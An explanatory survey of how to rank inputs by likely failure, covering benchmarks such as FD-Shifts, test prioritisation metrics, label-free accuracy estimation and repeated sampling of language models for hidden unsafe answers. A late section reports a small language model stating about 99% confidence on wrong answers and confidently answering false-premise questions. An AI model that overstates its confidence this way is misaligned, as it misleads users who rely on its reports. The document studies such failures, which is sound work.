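Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark in 2022 in response to research on outlier detection. Researchers in that field often promised methods that would catch a classifier's mistakes, but they measured whether a score could separate images like the training data from other kinds of images.

An unusual input isn't necessarily a failure, so this test can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into apes and bears. The test gives a score credit for flagging an unfamiliar gibbon that the classifier correctly labels "ape", and for not flagging an ordinary bear that the classifier mistakes for an ape. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) make the same objection in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, pointing out that even a perfect outlier detector would miss every mistake on familiar inputs.

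Jaeger and colleagues instead scored each method on the classifier's actual failures, under four conditions:

- ordinary test images from the same source as the training data
- images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, each at five strengths
- new subclasses, such as a kind of ape that was missing from training
- new classes, for which every answer is wrong

The experiments used six image datasets, with small convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet as classifiers. The methods included the highest class probability, entropy, the largest logit, versions of these averaged over 50 passes with dropout, and three methods that train a network to estimate its own reliability. The transformer experiments also included the Mahalanobis distance, which was the leading method for outlier detection at the time.

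The table compares two of these statistics on the transformer. BREEDS regroups ImageNet into 13 broad classes, and CAMELYON contains tissue images from several hospitals.

| Test images | Accuracy | Failure AUROC, highest probability | Failure AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 98.8% | 0.949 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10, damaged | 93.2% | 0.928 | 0.861 |
| BREEDS, ordinary | 97.9% | 0.943 | 0.852 |
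| BREEDS, new subclasses | 75.9% | 0.782 | 0.634 |
| CAMELYON, ordinary | 99.6% | 0.981 | 0.779 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 83.4% | 0.786 | 0.682 |
| CIFAR-10 plus new classes from CIFAR-100 | – | 0.972 | 0.982 |
| SVHN plus digits left out of training | – | 0.938 | 0.973 |

The Mahalanobis distance finds failures better only in the last two rows, where every failure is an image of a new class. In the other six rows, the classifier's mistakes are on classes it was trained on, and the distance is clearly worse at finding them. Anyone who chose a statistic using a benchmark of only new classes would have chosen the wrong one for most of these conditions.

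Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat the highest class probability across the whole range of conditions. It didn't always come first, but it won overall because it never did very badly compared with the others. Averaging it over dropout passes was often slightly better. ConfidNet, one of the specially trained methods, reached a failure AUROC of 0.956 on ordinary CAMELYON images with the convolutional network, against 0.892 for the highest probability. But on animal photographs from camera traps, ConfidNet reached only 0.708, against 0.891 for the highest probability.

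The results also count against choosing a statistic by the type of uncertainty it is supposed to measure. Mutual information between dropout passes had no advantage in finding new kinds of input in these experiments, although in theory it should be good at this because the passes should give different predictions for such inputs.

#### Rounding and scale

The highest probability can perform badly purely because of rounding. A computer that stores numbers with 32 bits rounds a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1, so all images with that value are tied. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the images and lowered the failure AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. With 16 bits, the AUROC fell to 0.693. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax with 64 bits. A team that finds many images with a fit of exactly 1 should check for rounding before trying another statistic.

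Liang and colleagues found a second problem. The ranking depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose a three-class model gives one image logits that are 1 and 5 below its top logit, and gives another image two logits that are both 1.5 below. The highest probabilities are 0.73 and 0.69, so the second image has the worse fit. Doubling every logit doesn't change the predicted classes, but the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.91, so the first image now has the worse fit. The margins between the top two logits are 1 and 1.5, and they keep their order at any scale.

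They therefore propose ranking by margins between raw logits, and they report better results than with softmax scores on a range of classifiers, including under moderate shifts. Kalita and Singh also computed the margin from logits but found no such gain. The benefit probably depends on how the classifier was trained, and a team can check for it on its own validation set with almost no extra work.

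### What Traub and colleagues changed

FD-Shifts ranked its methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve. Traub and colleagues, some of whom worked on FD-Shifts, object to the weight this area gives to failures near the best-fit end.

That weight comes from dividing the failures by the number of inputs kept. If the best-fitting of 1,000 validation images is a failure, the risk is 100% when the team keeps one image, at least 50% when it keeps two and at least 33% when it keeps three. The area averages all these rates. A failure at position $t$, counting from the best fit, therefore adds

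$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac1t+\frac1{t+1}+\dots+\frac1N\right)$$

to the area. For $N = 1{,}000$, a failure in first place adds about eleven times as much as one in the middle of the ranking.

They propose dividing by the total number of images instead of the number kept. Each point on the new curve is then the share of all images that are failures and that the team would keep. A failure in first place counts twice as much as one in the middle, because the team would keep it at twice as many cut-offs. The area under the new curve, which they call AUGRC, has a simple relation to accuracy $a$ and failure AUROC $A$:

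$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-A)\,a\,(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

In the running example, $a = 0.9$ and $A \approx 0.79$, which gives 0.024. Averaged over all cut-offs, about 2.4% of all images would be undetected failures. A random ranking would give 5% and a perfect one 0.5%. The formula also shows that raising either the accuracy or the AUROC while the other stays the same always improves the score, which is not true of the old area.

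Traub and colleagues give a real case on CIFAR-10. Deep Gamblers, which trains the network to abstain on some inputs, was more accurate and ranked failures better than entropy averaged over dropout passes. Yet it scored worse on the old area, because it had placed a handful of the 446 failures among its best-fitting images. Many of the images at that end were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so a better score on the old area may partly reflect luck with labelling errors.

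Re-scoring 13 methods on the FD-Shifts data with a second measure changed the top three methods on five of the six datasets. Each test set was randomly resampled 500 times to check that the orderings were stable. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the Deep Gamblers score moved from eighth place to third. The highest class probability changed position less, ranking fifth on the camera-trap photographs, third on CIFAR-100 and twelfth on CIFAR-10 under both measures.

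The highest probability, which FD-Shifts had recommended, ranks twelfth of 13, but the methods perform similarly. It lets through 0.49% of CIFAR-10 images on average, compared with 0.41% for the best method, and part of that gap comes from differences in the classifiers themselves. Traub and colleagues found no method that consistently beat the highest probability across all the conditions.

### Finding failures early in software testing

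Software testers judge a ranking by how soon the failures appear, and their usual measure is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. If the $M$ failures among $N$ inputs are at positions $r_1,\dots,r_M$, counting from the worst fit,

$$\mathrm{APFD}=1-\frac{r_1+\dots+r_M}{NM}+\frac1{2N}$$

A random order gives 50% on average. The best possible value is below 100%, because the failures cannot all be in first place. With a failure rate of $f$ and a failure AUROC of $A$, some algebra gives

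$$\mathrm{APFD}=A(1-f)+\tfrac f2,\qquad \mathrm{AUGRC}=f\,(1-\mathrm{APFD})$$

So for one finished model, all three measures rank the statistics in the same order. In the running example, the APFD is about 76% and the maximum possible is 95%. If half of the inputs were failures, the maximum would be 75%, so comparing APFD values between datasets with very different failure rates is misleading.

#### The 2022 replication

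DeepGini, which ranks test inputs by their Gini score, beat neuron coverage and surprise adequacy in its original experiments. Weiss and Tonella repeated the comparison using their own code, 38 competing methods and 100 separately trained models for each of four datasets.

Weiss and Tonella also changed the difficult test inputs. The original experiments had used adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker alters just enough to change the predicted class. Such an image tends to end up near the decision boundary, where the Gini score is high, so the test favoured DeepGini. Weiss and Tonella instead used damaged inputs, such as noisy images and film reviews with typing errors. On handwritten digits (MNIST), DeepGini's APFD was above 98% with the adversarial examples in the original experiments and 88% with the damaged images.

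The table gives the APFD on clean inputs, then the APFD when the test set also contains damaged ones. The IMDb task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative.

| Statistic | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini score | 98% / 88% | 86% / 72% | 71% / 69% | 74% / 69% |
| Highest probability | 98% / 88% | 86% / 72% | 71% / 69% | 74% / 69% |
| Entropy | 98% / 87% | 86% / 72% | 71% / 69% | 74% / 69% |
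| Disagreement under dropout | 97% / 91% | 84% / 73% | – | 60% / 57% |
| Distance-based surprise | 92% / 70% | 77% / 71% | 61% / 58% | 66% / 65% |
| Strong-activation coverage | 51% / 70% | 50% / 60% | 50% / 50% | 51% / 50% |

The first three rows are almost identical, and on IMDb they have to be, because there are only two classes. Surprise was better than chance everywhere but always worse than the simple statistics, and coverage was mostly close to chance. Surprise was also slow. Distance-based surprise took about 18 minutes to rank an MNIST test set, compared with one second for the highest probability.

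#### The 2026 comparison

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, propose a method, DuFP, that did beat the simple statistics. It uses the features of the training images, in four steps:

1. For each class, find the distance $r_c$ from the test image to a near neighbour among that class's training images. The method uses the $k$-th nearest, with $k$ a fixed share of the class size. A short distance means that the image lies in a dense part of the class.
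2. Compute an ambiguity score, which compares how well the features support the predicted class and its strongest competitor.
3. Compute an atypicality score, which is high if the image lies in a sparse part of its predicted class.
4. Take logarithms, rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 over the test set, and rank by a weighted average.

If the classes are equally large, the ambiguity score reduces to the ratio $r_{\text{predicted}}/r_{\text{competitor}}$ and the fit score to the distance $r_{\text{predicted}}$. Suppose one image is 0.2 from its predicted class and 0.4 from the competitor, and another is 0.6 and 1.2 away. Both ratios are 0.5, so the images are equally ambiguous. But the second is three times as far from its predicted class, so DuFP gives it the worse fit.

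The evaluation compared DuFP with 23 existing methods, 22 of which could rank a whole test set. It used four image datasets and two text datasets, each in a clean, a damaged and an adversarial version. DuFP had the highest APFD in 14 of these 18 settings and the second highest in the other four. The table shows results for the clean versions, with the failure AUROC calculated from the APFD and the model's accuracy.

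| Data | Accuracy | APFD, highest probability | APFD, DuFP | AUROC, highest probability | AUROC, DuFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.5% | 83.7% | 87.5% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 77.1% | 78.8% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| SVHN | 95.4% | 88.7% | 90.9% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-100 | 88.8% | 86.9% | 87.4% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AG News | 93.5% | 85.1% | 86.3% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| DBpedia | 99.0% | 90.7% | 95.6% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

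The gain is large on Fashion-MNIST and DBpedia and hardly noticeable on ImageNet-100. Most of the other recent methods did not improve on the simple statistics. The margin and entropy had an average rank of 5.8. Of the methods designed specifically for prioritisation, only PRIMA did as well, and it could run in only half of the settings. So the conclusion of the 2022 replication still holds for most of the recent methods, with DuFP as the exception. An independent replication would make DuFP's result more convincing.

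On clean Fashion-MNIST images, distance-based surprise had an APFD of 77% in the 2022 comparison and 49% in the 2026 one. The 2026 comparison divided the range of surprise values into buckets and chose inputs that covered new buckets as quickly as possible, rather than ranking inputs by surprise. This method gives no priority to surprising inputs, and once every bucket is covered, the rest of the order is arbitrary. The low figure is therefore weak evidence about distance as a fit statistic, and DuFP itself relies on distances.

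The studies also disagree about adversarial examples. Weiss and Tonella had warned that these make softmax scores look too good. But in Li and colleagues' 2026 test sets, which were half ordinary and half attacked images, ranking by the highest softmax probability did no better than chance on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with APFDs between 50% and 52%. DuFP reached 67%, 56% and 66% on the same sets. Softmax probably did badly because some of the five attacks keep changing the image after the predicted class has flipped, until the classifier is confident in the wrong answer. Adversarial examples can make a softmax score look better or worse depending on the attack, so they are a poor substitute for natural failures.

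#### When adding distance makes the ranking worse

DuFP improved on confidence by using distances, but Gogulapati found that a simpler distance did worse than confidence. He used 1,000 reference images to measure how far each CIFAR-10 image was from the average of its predicted class, then trained a logistic regression on another 1,000 images to predict errors from several statistics.

| Statistic | Failure AUROC |
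|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.923 |
| Entropy | 0.923 |
| Both together | 0.924 |
| Distance | 0.822 |
| All three together | 0.881 |

Adding the distance lowered the AUROC by 0.04, even though the distance alone does better than chance. This can happen because logistic regression chooses the weights that make the known outcomes most probable, not those that best rank failures below successes. The data used to fit the regression also contained only 76 errors. The regression gave the distance a little over a third of the weight it gave entropy, which may have been enough to push many correct but unusual images below real errors.

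The loss also meant the team could safely accept fewer predictions. With a threshold certified to keep the error rate among accepted images below 5%, they could accept 84.8% of the test images using entropy and 80.6% using the combination of all three. With only 250 calibration images, they could not certify any threshold for the combination.

This result comes from one network, trained once, on clean images. The distance measure was also crude, since it ignored correlations between features and treated each class as a single cluster. DuFP compares an image with its near neighbours among tens of thousands of training images, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they do mean that a team should test a combined statistic against plain confidence on validation images not used to fit the combination.

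### Failures that appear only under repeated sampling

Unlike a classifier, which gives the same answer every time, a language model usually samples its answer, so the same prompt can succeed now and fail later. Statistics such as cross-model perplexity rank individual answers. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) instead ranks prompts by how likely they are to produce a failure that a short test missed.

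If a prompt fails with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p = 1\%$, this is about 5% in five attempts and 78% in 150. Two small open models responded to 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, five times per prompt and then 150 times per prompt in a separate run. A response counted as a failure if an automated judge rated it unsafe.

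| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers in the short run | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers in the long run | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in the short run | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in the long run | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in the short run | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, failed in the long run | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The short run estimated the overall rate of unsafe answers almost perfectly, but it missed about half of the prompts that could produce an unsafe answer from Qwen and more than two thirds of those that could produce one from Gemma.

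To find the missed prompts, they trained a model on the short run to predict failure from a prompt's wording and meaning. When it scored a prompt, its training data excluded all prompts with the same intent. They then ranked the prompts that had passed all five attempts by their predicted risk of failure. In the highest-risk tenth, 201 of 493 prompts (40.8%) later failed with Qwen, 2.5 times the average rate. With Gemma, 40 of 561 (7.1%) later failed, 1.9 times the average. These tenths contained 25% of the failures that the short run had missed for Qwen and 19% for Gemma.

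Ranking prompts by a much simpler statistic, the share of each prompt's 20 nearest neighbours that had failed in the short run, did nearly as well, finding failures at 2.3 and 1.8 times the average rate. Logistic regression on the same features as the main model reached 1.6 and 1.5 times. The hidden failures apparently occur in clusters of similar prompts, which a neighbour count detects directly.

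Some of the hidden failures may be mistakes by the judge. One author rated 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with 80% of the verdicts. Even rare mistakes matter, because a single failure in 150 attempts is enough to label a prompt as having a hidden failure. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, about 14% of perfectly safe prompts would get that label. The ranking may therefore be partly finding the kinds of prompt that the judge tends to get wrong.

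### Predicting a failure and preventing it

A good ranking can be used to act automatically on low values. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps. A small language model acted as a critic, predicting at each step whether the agent would eventually fail. On tasks it hadn't trained on, the critic predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94.

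When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions. It could intervene up to three times per task. Each intervention ran with the critic's raw probabilities and with corrected ones, making four set-ups. The table compares the agent alone with the best of the four.

| Tasks | Agent | Success rate alone | Best success rate with the critic |
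|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| GAIA (research and tool use) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

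The critic never helped on the first two sets of tasks, even though picking the best of four set-ups flatters it. To explain this, Vasudev and colleagues count two kinds of change. A recovery is a task that the agent fails alone and completes with the critic. A disruption is the reverse. If the agent fails a share $p$ of tasks alone, recovers a share $r$ of those and loses a share $d$ of the ones it would have completed, the success rate changes by

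$$pr-(1-p)d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a trial of 50 ALFWorld tasks, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, so intervening should help only if the agent fails more than 82% of tasks. It failed 89%, and the critic did help a little. On HotPotQA the agents failed less than half of the tasks, which left many successes to disrupt.

The values of $r$ and $d$ include variation between runs, because an agent that repeats a task without a critic will sometimes get a different result. This variation affects both recoveries and disruptions, so it should largely cancel out of the change in the success rate. But the 56% is not purely damage by the critic.

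Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a perfect critic would have raised success by only 4 to 8 percentage points, because the agents often couldn't use the correction. Inspecting a case, unlike intervening in it, can't turn a success into a failure. A team that wants to intervene automatically should first measure $p$, $r$ and $d$ in a small trial.

### What to expect from the 50 worst-fit cases

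A team with time to inspect 50 of its 2,000 test images will want to know how many of them are likely to be failures. The AUROC and the failure rate don't settle this exactly, because two rankings with the same AUROC can differ at the extremes. For a rough answer, assume that the fit values of failures and successes follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of $A$ then puts the centres $\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(A)$ standard deviations apart, and the expected numbers of failures among the worst-fit 50 are:

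| Failure rate | AUROC 0.5 | AUROC 0.7 | AUROC 0.8 | AUROC 0.9 | AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 10 | 18 | 31 | 40 |
| 10% | 5 | 18 | 29 | 42 | 48 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 32 | 42 | 49 | 50 |

In the running example, with a failure rate of 10% and an AUROC of 0.79, the answer is about 27.

The larger numbers are probably too optimistic for statistics based on class probabilities. If a classifier's probabilities are about right, an image with a highest probability of 0.5 has a 50% chance of failure. If few images have much lower values, close to half of the worst-fit 50 will be successes. Gogulapati's classifier shows a mild version of this. Given its AUROC and failure rate, the two bell curves predict 473 errors among the worst-fit 1,000 test images, but there were 427.

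If the validation and test images are exchangeable, the team can estimate the number of failures more directly by counting those among the worst-fit 25 validation images and doubling the count. If it finds 14, it should expect about 28 among the 50 test images. With only 25 validation images, the 95% range for the underlying rate is 35% to 76%, or 17 to 38 failures among the 50 test images.

Even an accurate count of failures among the worst-fit images can give a false impression of the whole ranking. For the convolutional network on CAMELYON, Jaeger and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.0% and a failure AUROC of 0.89 on ordinary images, but 73.9% and 0.71 on images from the new hospital. By the bell-curve estimate, the worst-fit 50 of 2,000 images would contain about 33 failures for ordinary images and 34 for those from the new hospital, because the higher failure rate makes up for the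 poorer ranking. The other 1,950 images would contain about 87 failures for ordinary images and about 488 for those from the new hospital.

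## When do the best-fit inputs fail?

A team with unlabelled images can't check its rankings against test labels, as the researchers could in the experiments so far. Two situations can have the same model, validation data and test inputs but different correct answers for some of those inputs. Any statistic computed without the test labels would be the same in both, so the team couldn't use it to tell which situation it was in.

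Suppose 100 of the 2,000 test images in the running example are of a new kind, such as photographs of toy animals, and the classifier gives them all a very high fit. The team sorts the test images using the cut-offs from its validation table. The 1,900 ordinary images split evenly into five groups of 380, and the new ones bring the best-fit group to 480. The classifier makes about 190 errors on the ordinary images. It may get all 100 new images right or all of them wrong.

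1. The team computes its statistic from the inputs, the model and the validation data, which are the same in both situations.
2. Every image therefore gets the same value and the same place in the ranking in both.
3. Any failure rate that the team estimates from these values is also the same in both.
4. The true failure rates are 9.5% (190 errors) and 14.5% (290 errors), so the estimate must be wrong by at least 2.5 percentage points in one of the two situations.

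More validation images from the old source wouldn't help, because they contain no toy animals. If the classifier is wrong about all the new images, the expected numbers are:

| Group, by validation cut-offs | Test images | Failures predicted from the validation table | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst fit | 380 | 114.0 | 114.0 |
| Second | 380 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| Third | 380 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
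| Fourth | 380 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Best fit | 480 | 7.2 | 105.7 |
| All | 2,000 | 191.5 (9.6%) | 290.0 (14.5%) |

Without the new images, the team would have predicted a 10% failure rate. Adding them lowers the prediction to 9.6% but raises the true rate to 14.5%. The failure AUROC drops from 0.79 to about 0.56, and the best-fit group now has a failure rate of 22%, higher than every group except the worst-fit one. The new images also have high conformal p-values, so a test for poor fit would not flag them.

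The team's one clue is that the best-fit group contains 480 images instead of the expected 400. If the two sets were exchangeable, this count would have a standard deviation of about 31, so an excess of 80 is unusual. But the excess would be the same even if the classifier were right about every new image.

### What the team has to assume

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives the general result. Even a team that knows the full distributions of its labelled data and of the test inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's test accuracy only if the team's assumptions determine the label probabilities for every test input.

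Suppose two different sets of label probabilities are both compatible with what the team knows. Wherever they differ on an input, at least one class is more probable under the first set than under the second, because each input's probabilities add up to 1 in both sets. A classifier that picks such a class for each of these inputs is more accurate under the first set than under the second. The team can't tell which set is true, so it can't determine the classifier's accuracy. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a similar limit on training a classifier, which is that labelled data from one source and unlabelled data from another may not show which features to rely on.

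If validation and test inputs are exchangeable, the failure rates in the validation table also apply to the test set. But it is enough that inputs with the same fit fail equally often in both sets, even if the mix of fits differs. In the example above, this weaker assumption fails for the best-fit group, whose failure rate rises from 1.5% in validation to 22% in test.

Two other common assumptions are covariate shift and label shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the label probabilities for any given input stay the same, and every kind of input in the test set also appears in the labelled data. Under label shift, the class proportions change but the mix of inputs within each class stays the same. Garg and colleagues give a two-class example in which the same test inputs imply different failure rates under the two assumptions.

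In a simpler version, 90% of cats and 40% of dogs have pointed ears, and the validation images are half cats and half dogs. A classifier that uses only the ears predicts "cat" with 69% confidence when they are pointed and "dog" with 86% confidence when they are floppy. In the test set, 80% of the animals have pointed ears.

| | Validation | Test, under covariate shift | Test, under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
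| Share with pointed ears | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of cats | 50% | 58% | 80% |
| Failure rate, pointed ears | 31% | 31% | 10% |
| Failure rate, floppy ears | 14% | 14% | 40% |
| Overall failure rate | 25% | 27% | 16% |

Under label shift, the classifier fails less often overall, but its ranking reverses. Images with floppy ears fit better than the others but now fail four times as often, because many show cats. The stable mistakes that Kalita and Singh reported on retinal scans also came partly from changed class proportions.

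If the team knows that only the class proportions have changed, it can correct for the change without test labels. It solves $0.9c + 0.4(1-c) = 0.8$, finds that the share of cats, $c$, is 80%, and reweights the validation images of each class to match. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) uses the same kind of correction and also requires every class in the test set to occur in the labelled data. Toy animals would break that condition if they count as a new class.

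Other methods make other assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) mentions some that need the user to describe what has changed and others that need to know the label distribution. Its own method allows the class proportions and a few features to change together. The team can't tell from the images alone which assumption is right, so it needs outside knowledge, such as the fact that the new photographs come from a cat shelter.

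Confidence can still be useful in practice. Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence, sets a threshold on the fit so that the share of validation inputs below it equals the validation failure rate. The share of test inputs below the same threshold is then the estimated test failure rate. Across image and text datasets with artificial damage, re-collected test sets and new subgroups, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. So on many real shifts, confidence falls roughly in line with accuracy. But Garg and colleagues note that the method must fail on some shifts. With the 100 toy animals above the threshold, it would estimate a failure rate of 9.5%, which is correct only if the classifier is right about all 100.

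### How a wrong answer gets a high fit

A classifier can learn a cue that works in training but has little to do with the correct answer. Suppose it is trained to tell cows from camels, with equal numbers of each. Grass appears in 99% of the cow photographs and 1% of the camel photographs. The animal's shape indicates the right answer 90% of the time, whatever the background. About 9.9% of cow photographs show grass and a camel-like shape, compared with 0.9% of camel photographs, so a well-trained classifier gives such a photograph a 92% probability of being a cow.

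The classifier gives "cow" a probability of 92% for this combination, which is exactly right in the training data. But if half of the camels in the test set stand on grass, 45% of camel photographs have this combination, and "cow" is wrong for 82% of the photographs that have it, while the classifier still gives it a probability of 92%. Rotating or blurring the photograph slightly leaves the grass in place, so the answer probably won't change either. A validation set of 1,000 photographs from the original source would contain only about five camels on grass, too few for a reliable failure rate.

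High-fit failures can also become more common because the model improves. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) had language models design rocket engines. A design succeeded if it was feasible (printable and able to fit into the available space) and had the right mass. A verifier, a separate model that checks the designs, scored only feasibility. If this score is used as a fit statistic for overall success, a feasible design with the wrong mass gets a high value.

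If $q$ is the share of failed designs that are feasible, the failure AUROC of the verifier's score is a weighted average:

$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{infeasible}} + q\,A_{\text{feasible}}$$

$A_{\text{infeasible}}$ measures how well the score separates successes from infeasible designs, and $A_{\text{feasible}}$ measures how well it separates successes from feasible designs with the wrong mass. $A_{\text{feasible}}$ is about 0.5 because the score is almost unrelated to mass.

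| | Successful designs | $q$ | $A_{\text{infeasible}}$ | $A_{\text{feasible}}$ | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 2.6% | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| After further training | 9.5% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The designer became more than three times as successful because it learned to produce feasible designs. The verifier was still good at recognising infeasible designs, but nearly all the remaining failures were of a kind it had never measured. The mix of failures also affects the overall AUROC in the toy-animal example, where the statistic has an AUROC of 0.79 for the 190 ordinary failures and 0.11 for the 100 new ones, giving a weighted average of 0.56. A team that retrains its model to fix failures among the worst-fit inputs should therefore measure the failure AUROC again, because the old figure included the failures it has just removed.

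### When unfamiliar images get a higher likelihood

A generative model learns the distribution of its training inputs and can produce new ones. Many such models also assign a probability density, or likelihood, to any input. Likelihood can fail as a fit statistic because unfamiliar inputs don't always get low density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles that gives a higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to its own training images. A team that ranked inputs by likelihood would find the house numbers at the best-fit end.

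However, Glow never produces images that look like house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues think this is because a model doesn't typically produce the inputs to which it assigns the highest density. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a real sequence will have about 600 heads.

For a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, the density is highest at the centre, but samples lie about $\sqrt d$ away from it. With 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, the typical distance is about 55, and nearly all samples fall between 53 and 58. The density at the centre is $e^{1536}$ times as high as at the typical distance, but the region around the centre is so small that samples practically never land there.

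They therefore test whether the likelihood is typical, so that unusually high values count against an input too. For a batch of $M$ test inputs, the statistic is

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\ln p(x_m) - \hat H\right|,$$

where $\hat H$ estimates the model's entropy, the average of $-\ln p$ that it should produce. A high $\hat\epsilon$ means a poor fit.

1. Estimate $\hat H$ by averaging $-\ln p$ over the training set.
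2. Draw many batches of size $M$ at random from a held-out validation set and compute $\hat\epsilon$ for each.
3. Set the threshold at the value that 99% of these batches stay below.
4. Flag the test batch if its $\hat\epsilon$ is above the threshold.

The threshold comes from held-out images because the training images may have unusual values, as with feature distances. No step needs labels. The table shows how many batches of unfamiliar images the test flagged. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothes, and NotMNIST contains pictures of letters.

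| Model and training images | Test images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

False-alarm rates for these models were between 1% and 5%. The test works well for most batches of ten or more, but the results for pairs suggest it would rank single images poorly. It also cannot identify 100 unusual images scattered among 1,900 ordinary ones.

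In the last row, letters and clothes have almost the same likelihoods, so larger batches don't help. Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar overlap with a Glow model trained on faces and tested on CIFAR-10, and describe the overlap as a fundamental limitation of using likelihoods. The typicality explanation is also open to dispute. Nalisnick and colleagues mention that Choi and colleagues considered typicality in 2019 and concluded that it was not a crucial factor.

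Density also depends on how the data is stored. Suppose an image's average brightness $b$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If a program stores $b^2$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2b)$, which is 5 for a dark image with $b = 0.1$ and 0.56 for a bright one with $b = 0.9$. The images and the chance of drawing any of them haven't changed, but the dark ones now appear to fit much better. The typicality test has the same problem because it uses the same densities.

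### A language model with 99% confidence

A language model's wrong answers can have the same high fit as its right ones, even on ordinary questions. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to developers, on general-knowledge and multiple-choice questions. They had it state its confidence in each answer on a scale up to 100. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8, and the failure AUROC was 0.471 (95% interval 0.456 to 0.485), slightly worse than chance. On 68% of the questions, the model gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 80.

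Three other small models were also close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.47, 0.50 and 0.52. A program graded the answers by matching them to reference answers, so it may have marked some correct answers as wrong, but these errors are very unlikely to hide a strong signal. The result applies only to stated confidence, because Apple's interface doesn't give access to the model's internal probabilities.

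Pandey and colleagues also asked the model 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist. It should have objected or declined to answer, but it confidently answered 69% of them. These questions play the same role as the toy animals above.

A classifier trained on 15 other visible features of a single answer, including length, readability and hedging words, separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55. Answer length alone reached 0.68 on mathematical word problems but was no better than chance on general-knowledge questions.

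Sampling five answers to each question and measuring their agreement worked much better, with AUROCs of 0.749 on general-knowledge questions and 0.789 on word problems. Pandey and colleagues then had the system decline to answer when the samples disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, the system answered 29 and got 24 right, while the model alone got 44 right and 59 wrong. The agreement check therefore removed 54 of the 59 errors, but it also lost 20 correct answers and required generating five times as many answers. For the other five errors, the samples agreed enough to pass the check.

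### A pattern that held for one task

A label-free statistic may seem to work because a team has tested it only on closely related cases. Cieślak and Łubiński report such a result from their engine experiments. To pick the best design from a batch, their system added the feasibility score to a score for mass. Once most designs were feasible, small differences in the feasibility score could still outweigh differences in mass. Discarding the infeasible designs first and choosing among the rest by mass then usually worked better.

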